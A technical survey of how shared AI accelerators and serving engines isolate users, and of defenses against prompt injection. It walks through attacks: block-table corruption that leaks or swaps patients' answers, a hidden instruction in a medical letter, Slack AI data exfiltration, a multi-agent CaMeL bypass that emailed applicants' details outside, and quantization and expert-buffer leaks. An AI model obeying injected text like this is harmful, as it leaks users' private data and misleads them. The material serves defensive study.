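# Isolating prompts, data and model reasoning between users of a shared AI accelerator

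## How users share an accelerator, and what isolation requires

Large language models run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). One user's request uses only a small part of a chip's computing capacity, so companies that sell access to a model run many customers' requests on the same chips, often in the same computation. These customers, who have no reason to trust one another, are called tenants. Software called a serving engine queues their requests and runs the model. Two widely used open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang.

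Isolation means that one tenant cannot access what another sends or receives, and that this data does not influence the first tenant's answers. An operating system normally keeps programs apart by giving each its own memory. A serving engine, however, is a single program that holds every tenant's text in a shared pool of memory, so for most of a request's lifetime only the engine's bookkeeping separates one tenant from another.

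### The path of two requests

Suppose Ana and Ben use the same assistant. Ana pastes in a medical letter and asks what it means, while Ben asks for help with a short email. The company that runs the assistant puts 500 tokens of its own instructions before every request (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit a model reads and writes). With those instructions, Ana's request is 1,000 tokens long and Ben's is 540.

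Both requests reach the server as text and sit in ordinary CPU memory. A chat template then adds markers for who is speaking, and the company's instructions go in front. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the model's input is a single sequence of tokens, so Ana's question and her letter are now parts of one list of integers. vLLM then gives each request an identifier, records its arrival time and places it in a waiting queue, according to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, which follows the engine's code as of August 2025.

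The engine then works in steps. In each step, a scheduler selects requests, the model runs once over all of them, and the engine collects the new tokens. The requests that go through the model together are called a batch. For *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) read the code and documentation of ten engines and found that all ten work this way and, by default, admit requests in order of arrival. A token budget limits the size of each step. In vLLM, the default budget is between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, depending on memory. Ana's and Ben's prompts total 1,540 tokens, so they fit into one step even with the smallest default.

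The model reads the prompt in a phase called prefill. For every token, each layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Attention then compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point. The weight of position j for position i is exp(q_i · k_j / √d) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all positions up to i, where d is the dimension of the vectors. The output for position i is the weighted average of the value vectors. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced vLLM, that every other part of the model works on each position separately.

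That last fact matters for isolation because the engine joins Ana's prompt and Ben's prompt end to end into what Gordic calls a "super sequence" and relies on position indices and attention masks to keep each token's attention within its own request. Mathematically, Ben's text can enter Ana's answer only if attention reads the wrong keys and values, but errors in the code can also mix up their results. Each kernel, a small program that the accelerator runs, has to calculate the memory address of the row it works on. *CVE-2026-73558 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, reports that before vLLM 0.27.0, an overflow in that calculation could give one user in a batch another user's result.

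Prefill ends with the first output token. Decode then generates one new token per request per step in the simplest case. Computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it, so the engine keeps them in accelerator memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which consists of intermediate tokens that precede the answer and that services often hide from the user. The scheduler has no separate category for these tokens. According to the vLLM project's description of its version 1 design, the scheduler treats the user's tokens and the model's own tokens uniformly, and a scheduling decision is just a list of request identifiers with a number of tokens for each. If the trace includes speculation about Ana's diagnosis, the engine stores it in the same kind of memory as her letter.

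Finally, the engine turns token numbers back into text on the CPU and sends it out. If the reasoning trace is meant to stay hidden, software between the model and the user has to remove it.

| Stage | Place | Prompt and supplied data | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | CPU memory | Text | Does not exist yet |
| Tokenization and queue | CPU memory | One list of token numbers | Does not exist yet |
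| Prefill | Accelerator memory | Keys and values of every token, plus short-lived intermediate results | Does not exist yet |
| Decode | Accelerator memory; new token numbers also go to the CPU | The stored keys and values, which every step reads again | Keys and values in the same pool, growing token by token |
| Response | CPU memory | Token numbers, until the request ends | Text, which the service shows or removes |
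| Afterwards | Accelerator memory | Keys and values, until another request overwrites them | The same |

When accelerator memory runs short, an engine may also move a request's keys and values into CPU memory and bring them back later. Kwon and colleagues built vLLM so that it could either do this or discard the keys and values and recompute them.

### The KV cache and its block table

How much memory this takes depends on the model's architecture. Take a model with 80 layers and, in each layer, 8 key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention operation's keys and values) of dimension 128, with every number stored in 2 bytes. One token then needs

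2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the leading 2 stands for the key and the value. These are the dimensions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, for which *KV-LTM* (2026) works out the same figure. A word or so of text, a few bytes on the way in, has become a third of a megabyte. At a context of 128,000 tokens a single conversation fills 41.9 GB, by the calculation for Llama-3-70B in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), which is more than half the memory of an 80 GB chip before the model's own weights take any. Newer designs can be leaner. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report about 70 KB per token for their model, which stores one compressed vector per layer in place of separate keys and values for each head, against 516 KB for Llama-3.1 405B.

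Engines divide this memory into KV blocks of fixed size. A block holds 16 tokens by default in vLLM, so it takes 5 MiB in the 80-layer model. Ana's prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 63 blocks, or 315 MiB, with the last block half empty. Ben's 540 tokens need 34 blocks. If the model then writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning for Ana, they fill the empty half of her last block and 187 more blocks, so one block can hold both the end of her letter and the start of the model's reasoning about it.

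The engine takes blocks from a common queue of free blocks as each request grows, so Ana's and Ben's blocks end up scattered among each other. It records the assignment in a block table, which has one row for each active request. Entry i in a row gives the physical block that holds the request's i-th stretch of 16 tokens. To find the key and value at position 700 of Ana's prompt, the kernel divides 700 by 16, which gives 43 with a remainder of 12. It then looks up entry 43 in her row and reads slot 12 of the block listed there. Positions, entries and slots are all counted from zero.

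Kwon and colleagues took this idea from operating systems, which use page tables to map a program's memory to physical memory. Its weakness is that the attention kernel receives only a list of block numbers for each sequence. In vLLM, each row is an array of 32-bit integers that don't record who owns a block. If one of Ana's entries changes to the number of a block that belongs to Ben, the entry is still well formed, and the kernel reads Ben's keys and values without raising an error. Wang and colleagues base their whole attack on this weakness. They also note that the table's location has moved. An older component of vLLM keeps it in CPU memory and copies the active rows to the GPU before each pass. The newer component, now the default for dense models, keeps it in GPU memory when it runs on a GPU.

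When a large model is split across several accelerators, the scheduler in vLLM's original design sends the same block numbers to every chip, and each chip stores only its own share of the attention heads. With the 80-layer model on eight chips, each would keep one key-value head, or 640 KiB of every 5 MiB block. An error in the scheduler's copy of a table row would therefore reach all eight chips.

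### Why providers batch and cache

Serving one user at a time would avoid all of this sharing, but nobody does so at scale because it is too expensive. To produce one token during decode, the chip has to load all of the model's weights from memory. For 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, that is 140 GB, whether the step serves Ben alone or Ben and fifty strangers. Batching spreads this load over everyone in the step. Current engines also let requests join and leave the batch after every step, so that nobody has to wait for the longest answer to finish. As a result, the set of people whose data pass through the model together with Ana's keeps changing while she waits for her answer.

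The size of the batch depends on how many KV caches fit into memory. Kwon and colleagues report that on a 40 GB GPU, the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take 26 GB and leave 12 GB for the KV cache. That is enough for about 15,700 tokens, or seven requests at the model's maximum length of 2,048. Earlier engines reserved a continuous stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest possible output, and Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4 to 38.2 percent of the KV memory in those systems held the state of actual tokens. Allocating the memory in blocks cut the waste to less than one block per request and gave two to four times the throughput at the same latency. These figures are from 2023 and the baselines are long out of date, but providers still have the same incentive to share memory between users. Giving each tenant a fixed pool would bring back some of the waste.

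The 500 tokens of company instructions are the same for Ana, Ben and everybody else, so computing their keys and values for every request would waste computation in prefill. Engines therefore keep KV blocks in a prefix cache after a request ends and reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same text. According to *Automatic Prefix Caching*, in vLLM's documentation, the engine computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each full block from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. A match on block 30 therefore implies a match on all the blocks before it, which is necessary because a token's key and value depend on all the tokens that precede it.

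In the example, the instructions fill 31 blocks and a quarter of another. The engine stores the 31 full blocks once, in 155 MiB, and enters their numbers in both Ana's row and Ben's. Only 3 of Ben's 34 blocks are new, and his prefill shrinks from 540 tokens to 44.

Here two tenants read the same physical memory by design. If the hashing works, Ben gains no new text from this, because he can only match text that his own request already contains. But he gets his answer sooner, and he can infer from the speed that someone else sent the text before. The cache also keeps private text, including blocks that hold Ana's letter and blocks full of tokens that the model generated for her. Sun and Xiao report that providers describe retention times from about five minutes to 24 hours. Eviction doesn't erase a block's contents. The steps vLLM lists are to take the block from the head of the free queue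 and delete its number and hash from the index, so the old keys and values remain in place until the next owner overwrites them.

A request to vLLM can include a cache salt, a value that vLLM includes when it hashes the request's first block. Only requests with the same salt can share blocks. If Ana and Ben used different salts, vLLM would compute and store the 31 instruction blocks separately for each of them.

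### What isolation has to prevent

Leakage occurs when Ana or Ben learns something about the other's prompt, data, reasoning or output, which is a failure of confidentiality. Cross-user injection occurs when one of them changes what the model computes or answers for the other, which is a failure of integrity. The same defect can cause either. In two tests on a mock medical service, Wang and colleagues altered a single block table entry without changing the text of either request. In one test, the entry belonged to an attacker who had asked about flu, and the reply discussed another patient's lung cancer. In the other, they pointed the entry of a patient with crushing chest pain to the attacker's mild complaint, and the patient got the milder advice.

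A channel is any path by which information enters a computation, stays in it or leaves it, whether or not anyone intended it. The block table is a channel. Response time is also one, called a side channel because nobody designed it to carry information. The strictest isolation requirement is noninterference, which covers every channel by requiring that nothing one user does changes anything another user can observe. Both failures above violate it, because leaking Ana's letter to Ben requires something he sees to depend on the letter, and tampering with Ana's answer requires the answer to depend on what Ben did.

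Sun and Xiao count the following as observable in a serving engine: the arrival time and content of every token in every later request, the usage and billing records, and any rejection. If isolation required that one user's request affect none of these for other users, no engine that fills its batches from a common queue could provide it, since a long prompt from one user may make another wait. Their formal definition is therefore weaker. It compares the attacker's observations when the victim sends a secret text with those when the victim sends an equally long text that nobody else has used. The difference is measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that any test on the observations could show between the two cases. If the distance is zero, the attacker learns nothing about the content. The definition does not cover the length of the victim's text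 or the fact that the victim sent one.

*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that software can check more directly. A user owns the prompt and everything derived from it, including the KV cache, the intermediate tokens and the output, and each byte of private information must have exactly one owner at every moment of a batched computation. The rule catches the altered block table, because an attention step for Ben that reads Ana's blocks would mix two owners. It does not catch Ben's timing measurements, and the paper excludes side channels from its threat model. It also excludes the integrity of results, assuming that users would notice badly degraded answers. The chest-pain example gives reason to doubt this, because the wrong advice stayed on topic and sounded sensible.

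Isolation also requires defining who counts as "another user". A trust domain is the set of users or sessions that are allowed to see one another's data, and it doesn't have to match an account. Resellers and applications often serve many end users through one account with the model provider. If Ana and Ben are two such end users, the provider sees a single customer, so separating users by account does not isolate Ana's data from Ben's.

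### Three attackers, and a leak without one

An isolation measure is only as good as its assumptions about the attacker, and the literature works with three.

The weakest attacker can only send requests. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), which proposes a defence against timing leaks, defines its adversary as a legitimate API user who may send arbitrary requests to the service. Sun and Xiao assume an attacker with a few ordinary accounts, subject to the provider's rate limits. This attacker sees only the responses, timings and bills for their own requests and has no knowledge of other users' traffic. Anyone who can open an account could be this attacker, so any weakness they can exploit puts every customer of the service at risk.

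A stronger attacker runs code on the same chip or on the server that houses it. Wang and colleagues assume an unprivileged program that shares a physical machine with the victim's serving engine, under an operating system that enforces memory protection correctly. The program cannot read the engine's memory, but it can use Rowhammer, which accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in the rows next to it. One flipped bit in a block table may be enough for an attack. An ordinary customer of a hosted chatbot cannot run such a program, but someone who rents part of the same machine from a cloud company might be able to.

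The third attacker controls the serving engine or the host machine. Shi and colleagues took control of the engine by using a known flaw in vLLM before version 0.8.0 to run their own code inside it. They replaced the function that returns a request's block table with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two test users then introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the model greeted both as Alice. An administrator who controls the host can go further and inspect CPU memory or read accelerator memory directly. The main defense is confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data from the machine's own operator. A defense that works against one attacker may not work against another. For example, a cache salt works against people who only send requests, but a compromised engine can ignore it.

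Data can also reach the wrong user with no attacker involved. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to a cache of user information on ordinary servers rather than on an accelerator. OpenAI's software accessed this cache, a Redis database, through a pool of shared connections, each of which worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for responses. If the software cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the connection, and the next, unrelated request received it. This usually produced an error, but if the leftover data had the type that the new request expected, the software treated it as a valid answer. A server change at 1 a.m. on March 20 sharply increased the number of cancellations. The bug exposed chat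 titles and possibly the first messages of new conversations. It may also have exposed payment-related details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window.

No way of dividing the chip between tenants would have prevented this. As with the altered block-table entry, the software accepted data in the right form without checking whose data it was. Along with a patch to the library, OpenAI added redundant checks that the data the cache returns matches the user who requested it.

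## Separating instructions from input data inside one request

Suppose someone has tampered with the medical letter that Ana pastes in, adding a sentence below the signature in type too small to notice. The sentence instructs any AI system that reads the letter to describe the results as harmless. The model receives this sentence with the rest of the letter and may comply. This is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text inside a request's own input as an instruction.

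In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a cross-user injection affected the chest-pain patient. The patient's own text contained nothing hostile, but the model read hostile text from another user.

Perfect isolation between users would have protected the patient, but it would not help Ana. If she had her own server, noninterference would hold automatically, because no other user's actions could affect her. The hidden sentence would still reach the model, since Ana submitted it herself, and under the ownership rule of Shi and colleagues it even belongs to her. A defense against prompt injection would not have helped the patient, because a model that never obeyed instructions in documents would still have applied the right instruction to the wrong text.

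Usage varies, and NCC Group, a security company, applies "cross-user prompt injection" to any attack through text that someone else wrote. Some cases do look like both prompt injection and a leak between users. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on Slack AI, an assistant that searches a workplace's messages. The attacker posts an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague later asks about something confidential from a private channel, the assistant retrieves both messages, and the model follows the instruction and produces a link with the secret encoded in it. If the colleague clicks the link, the secret goes to the attacker. The accelerator worked correctly, even though one user learned another's data, because the application had put both people's text into one request before sending it to the serving engine.

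### Why a complete barrier defeats the request

Even if separate memory can keep Ben's text out of Ana's answer, there is an argument that it would not work for the letter.

1. Attention lets earlier tokens influence later ones, including the tokens of the answer.
2. A physical barrier between the letter and the rest of the request would stop that influence.
3. Ana's question needs the letter to influence the answer.
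4. Full separation would therefore defeat the request, and a design can only narrow the interface between instructions and data.

Attention certainly lets the letter in. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, split the attention output at a position c into two sums:

output(c) = Σ α(c, j) v(j) over instruction positions + Σ α(c, j) v(j) over data positions,

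where α(c, j) is the attention weight of position j and v(j) is its value vector. Each weight comes from an exponential, which is never exactly zero, so the second sum disappears only if something masks the letter out. The order of the text gives some protection. If the question comes first, the letter cannot alter the question's stored keys and values. But the answer comes after both and reads both.

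Even if the letter influences the output, a well-trained model might use its facts and ignore its commands. Pant and colleagues argue that no ordinary model can guarantee this. A token enters the model as a vector called an embedding, and the word "write" has the same embedding in an instruction as in a letter. If an internal vector is equally likely to have come from either source, the smallest possible error rate in guessing which one is ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the two sources' vector distributions, a measure Sun and Xiao also use to define leakage. With a distance of 0.9, the best guess is wrong 5 percent of the time. The error reaches zero only if the two distributions never overlap.

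For vectors deeper in the model, this overlap is an assumption of the paper, and a designer can try to prevent it. The rest of the proof concerns training. A finite set of examples cannot establish how a model will behave across the unlimited number of ways to encode the same text. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not determine how often attacks succeed, and a success rate of one in a million would be compatible with it.

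A complete barrier would stop the letter's influence almost by definition. If the letter sat on a chip with no connection to the one that produces the answer, its contents could not affect the answer. But a barrier can also be selective. The theorem exempts designs that mask the letter out of particular computations, and designs in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead. These designs block the letter's influence on some outputs and allow it on others.

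The argument that the task needs the letter to influence the model is strongest for Ana's actual question, since nobody can explain a letter without reading it. Pant and colleagues accept that forbidding all influence would rule out ordinary question answering, so their requirement covers only what they call control outputs: refusals, permissions for tool calls, the choice of policy and writes to memory. These must stay the same when the encoding of the untrusted text changes but its meaning does not. This requirement is weak, because a model that obeyed every command it found in a letter, in any encoding, would meet it. Even so, by their theorem, ordinary models cannot guarantee it.

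Other tasks need much less. If Ana wants the letter forwarded to her doctor, no model has to read it. If she wants to know the month of her next appointment, the answer can be limited to twelve options, and the hidden sentence can at worst select the wrong one. NCC Group recommends restricting output in this way, to a number or a choice from a fixed list instead of free text, and insists that ordinary code, not a model, check the value. How far the conclusion holds therefore depends on the request. Even a clean separation of instructions from data can leave some harm possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call, such as the account number on an invoice, even when the model follows only the user's instructions.

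### Role markers

Most services use the chat template to separate instructions from data. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, all text that enters a chat model has a role. The system role holds the operator's instructions, the user role holds Ana's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. Services that let a model use tools add a role for what the tools return, such as web pages. Special tokens, which have their own numbers in the model's vocabulary, mark where each message begins and ends.

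If a document could contain the tokens that mark message boundaries and roles, its author could close the current message and open a new one in the user role. The model would receive the forged message in exactly the same form as a real one. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) compares this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Modern templates therefore reserve these tokens. When the same characters appear inside a message, the tokenizer, which turns text into token numbers, splits them into several ordinary tokens.

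This protection has gaps. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, provides a tokenizer setting that turns typed markers into ordinary text, but it only affects tokens that the model's developer declared special. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found that in seven of nine tokenizer configurations, covering 15 of 19 released models, the setting missed 5 to 13 of the tokens that structure tool use. In four models, message text could also produce a role marker.

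The application must also be able to distinguish instructions from data before it can mark them. Ana pasted her letter into the same box as her question, so both have the user role and the template can't separate them. If she had uploaded the letter as a file, the service could have given it its own role.

A marker that nobody can forge helps only if it changes how the model treats the text, and often it changes little. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from a model's internal vectors. Since only the markers differed, the classifier could not rely on the wording. They then gave the models text written like a user's message inside tool-result markers. In three of the models, the classifier still assigned this text to the user role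 with a probability of 79 to 88 percent.

This confusion predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) send out secret data, the success rate was 2 percent where the measured confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. When the experimenters reworded forged reasoning neutrally but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent, so style appears to be a cause of these failures. Style also helps explain why imitation markers spelled out in ordinary tokens can work.

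### Training a model to respect the markers

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to follow the markers. Their software takes the instruction and the data as separate inputs, deletes any copies of the markers from the data, and joins the two inputs with reserved tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can join the characters around it into another. For training, they used ordinary instruction tasks and left half unchanged. In the other half, they added an instruction from an unrelated task to the data of each task that had any, sometimes after a fake answer and fake markers. The target response answers only the real instruction.

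They then tried to make two 7-billion-parameter models print a fixed word during 208 tasks. Hand-written attacks almost stopped working. A standard usefulness score rose from 67.2 to 67.6 percent on one model and fell from 80.0 to 78.7 percent on the other. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes an attack work, still succeeded more than half the time.

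SecAlign changes the training objective. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model which answer to avoid. SecAlign pairs each attacked prompt x with the response to the real instruction, y₁, and the response to the injected one, y₂, and minimizes

−log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] ).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the model at the start, σ the logistic function and β a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the model favors y₁ over y₂ more strongly than it did at the start. On two instruction-tuned models, the strongest optimized attack succeeded in 1 and 8 percent of cases, compared with 27 and 45 percent for StruQ, with no drop in the same kind of usefulness score.

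These results did not hold up against an attack designed for the architecture. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, searched for tokens that shift the model's attention to the injected instruction and away from everything else. The attack needed about 25 extra tokens to increase the weights in the data sum above until the instruction sum hardly mattered.

| Defense | Model | Attack | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
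|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-7B | Best hand-written | 96% | 1% |
| StruQ | Llama-7B | GCG | 97% | 58% |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B | GCG | 99% | 56% |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Best optimized attack in the original tests | 89% | 1% |
| SecAlign | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Best optimized attack in the original tests | 97% | 8% |
| SecAlign | Mistral | Attention-based, by Pandya and colleagues | – | 75% |
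| SecAlign | Llama-3 | Attention-based, by Pandya and colleagues | – | 57% |

The attention-based attacker has the model's weights and knows the full prompt. Someone who plants a sentence in a letter usually doesn't have this access, although the weights are public if the service is built on an open model.

SecAlign can also make a model less useful. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to larger models and to agent tasks. On a test of web navigation, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 62.2 percent of harmless tasks without the defense and 45.9 percent with it. One cause was that SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent prompts, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer.

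The revised method puts half of the injections at the beginning and uses the model's own responses as training targets. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted injections, random placement raised completion of harmless tasks from 15.5 to 84.5 percent, while attack success rose from 0 to 1.9 percent. The undefended model completed 59.8 percent of harmless tasks, and 14.7 percent of attacks on it succeeded. The model that resisted every attack also failed most harmless tasks, so attack success rates mean little without completion rates. Benchmarks with fixed attacks also overstate how well defenses work. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to 100 percent success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

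### Separate embeddings for data

A marker appears only at the edge of a message, so the model has to carry the role information from there to every token inside. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) encodes the role directly in each token. The modified model looks up a data token's embedding as usual, then rotates it by 90 degrees by splitting the vector into pairs of numbers and replacing each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). It leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation adds no parameters. The software that assembles the request decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing written in the data can undo the rotation.

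ASIDE was tested on six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 51,800 ordinary instruction examples that contained no attacks. For comparison, the same models were trained with markers and a prompt that explained which part was data. One test places a stray instruction among the instructions and then in the data, and a model scores well if it carries out the instruction only in the first case. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Across the six models, average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on a set of injections into text and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on attacks in the style of StruQ. Usefulness changed little. The gains were uneven, and on Llama 2 13B, injections into code succeeded slightly more often with ASIDE than without it.

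A further experiment supports the proposed mechanism. When the researchers gave the injected tokens the embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else, the model followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

ASIDE is also relevant to the proof by Pant and colleagues, which depends on overlap between instruction and data vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a linear classifier distinguished data from instructions without error at the first layer. Yet 41.3 percent of the StruQ-style attacks on that model succeeded, against 43.3 percent without the rotation. A model can therefore contain clear information about a token's source that has little effect on its behavior. All these attack figures come from single exchanges and fixed sets of attacks, so they do not show how well ASIDE would resist an attack optimized against it.

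### Reading the data in a separate context

Markers, training and rotation all leave the letter in the same attention sum as the instructions. The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, removes the letter from that sum. A privileged model with access to tools receives only Ana's request, and a quarantined model without tools processes the letter. NCC Group, which calls this the gatekeeper pattern, notes that the same underlying model can fill both roles, as long as each instance has its own set of capabilities.

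In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a full system built on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts fit together. Say Ana asks the assistant to put her follow-up appointment in her calendar. The privileged model writes a short program that uses the quarantined model to get the date, stores the date in a variable and passes it to the calendar tool. An interpreter runs the program. The hidden sentence reaches only the quarantined model and cannot add a step to the program.

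It could still supply a false date. If the task were to send the letter to the clinic at the address it gives, it could supply a false address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these tags and allows or refuses the call.

The serving engine treats the two contexts as separate requests, each with its own row in the block table. The privileged model's attention includes no sum over data tokens, so no wording of the letter, however well optimized, can affect the plan. But this protection depends on the engine keeping the two requests' KV blocks apart, and Wang and colleagues broke that separation.

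*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Performance fell more in newer tests with several cooperating agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for tool output it has never seen, so the researchers had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

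In one test, an injected command got past the protection. A coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained the command, had a quarantined model summarize them, and passed the summary to a notification agent as part of an instruction. The coordinator had treated the summary as untrusted, but the notification agent treated the whole message as coming from its user. Its privileged model therefore read the injected command and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

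The remedy is to split the messages that agents send each other as well. The instruction may not depend on any tool output, and values from tools travel in a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the split messages. Splitting the messages lowered task success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark more than the model's robustness. CaMeL's structure is better evidence for it than these results, though untrusted data can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes.

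But Ana asked what the letter means, so the plan has a single step, in which the quarantined model explains the letter and Ana reads the result. The hidden sentence cannot affect her calendar or email, but it is in the context of the model that writes her answer. Although NCC Group presents an incorrect summary as the worst remaining outcome in its example of summarizing product reviews, an incorrect summary of Ana's medical letter is what the attacker wanted.

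## Users processed in the same batch

The scheduler may put CaMeL's two contexts in one batch, as it does with Ana's and Ben's requests. Inside the model, a batch is a table of numbers with one row for each token. Without the prefix cache, Ana's prompt adds 1,000 rows and Ben's adds 540.

Batch isolation means that each user's output row depends only on that user's input. Formally, if f(x₁, …, x_B)ᵢ is the model's output for user i when B users send the inputs x₁ to x_B, then changing the other users' inputs never changes this output. This is noninterference restricted to the numbers computed in one pass through the model, so it does not cover timing or the choice of who gets into the batch.

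Most operations in a language model keep requests in the same batch isolated automatically. Matrix multiplication, normalization and activation functions process each row separately, and the mask and block table keep attention within one request. Isolation fails when an operation computes a value from all the rows in the batch and then applies it to every row.

### One rounding scale for the whole batch

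Quantization can do exactly that. To save memory and time, many services round the numbers inside a model to 8 bits, which leaves 256 possible values. The software has to decide how far apart these values lie. In dynamic quantization, it decides while the model is running, from the numbers it finds:

scale = (largest value − smallest value) / 255.

Suppose the scale is based on the largest and smallest values in the whole table, which are 1.55 and −1.00 for Ana's and Ben's ordinary requests. The scale is then 2.55 / 255 = 0.01, and three numbers in one of Ana's rows, 0.234, 0.162 and 0.041, round to 0.23, 0.16 and 0.04. Now Ben sends a different text, and one of his rows contains the value 24.50. The scale becomes 25.5 / 255 = 0.1, so Ana's three numbers round to 0.2, 0.2 and 0, even though her request hasn't changed.

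Information can also flow from Ana to Ben. If Ben keeps sending the same text, the rounding of his own numbers gets coarser whenever someone else's row contains an extreme value. This leaks the range of the numbers in the batch, which reveals far less than the text of a medical letter would.

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues found this flaw in 269 of 1,680 model files downloaded from Hugging Face (*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, 2025). The files use ONNX, a standard format that describes a model as a graph of operations. In all 269, the leak came from one operator, DynamicQuantizeLinear, which takes its minimum and maximum over the entire input, including the batch dimension. The researchers consider the leak potentially difficult to exploit. It also requires a service that batches different users' requests through such a file, so it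 doesn't affect someone who runs the model alone.

The remedy is to give each token its own scale, or several scales for different parts of its row. Ben's 24.50 then makes only Ben's rounding coarser. LLM engines already have kernels that work this way. PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* describes per-token and per-group quantization in vLLM. A developer's notes on one such kernel, monishver11's *Fused SiLU+Mul+FP8 Block Quantization CUDA Kernel*, explain that each group of threads handles one quantization group within one token.

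### Experts with limited room

Mixture-of-experts models can break batch isolation in a different way. In these models, some layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token, so each token uses 12.9 billion of the model's 46.7 billion parameters. A small network called the router scores the experts for every token.

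If many tokens prefer the same expert, that expert has too much work while the others sit idle. Some implementations therefore limit how many tokens an expert may process in one pass. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

buffer = round(k · C · B · T / n),

where k is the number of experts per token, C a slack factor, B the number of requests, T the number of tokens in each and n the number of experts.

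Suppose a batch holds two requests, one from Ben and one from Ana, with two tokens each. The model has two experts, sends each token to one of them and uses a slack factor of 1, so each expert has room for 1 · 1 · 2 · 2 / 2 = 2 tokens. Expert 1 scores highest for all four tokens. The router processes the rows in order and Ben's come first, so his two tokens fill expert 1 and leave no room for Ana's. Depending on the implementation, Ana's tokens either go to a lower-scoring expert or skip the experts and continue to the next layer unchanged. If Ben's text had been better suited to expert 2, Ana's tokens would have gone to expert 1.

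If each token uses two experts, being first in the batch only partly protects Ana. The router assigns all tokens to their first-choice experts before assigning any to their second-choice experts, so Ben's tokens can fill the expert that is the second choice for Ana's tokens.

Hayes and colleagues used this to change another user's answer, in what they call a toy setting. The attack failed on Mixtral's standard implementation, which doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can process, so they added a limit of 38 tokens per expert. Each batch held eight requests of 12 tokens each. The attacker controlled seven of them and always placed the target, a prompt that asked for 1 + 1, last. The attacker's program changed tokens at random and kept the changes that made the right answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled one expert and displaced the only target token that had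 used it, and the most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

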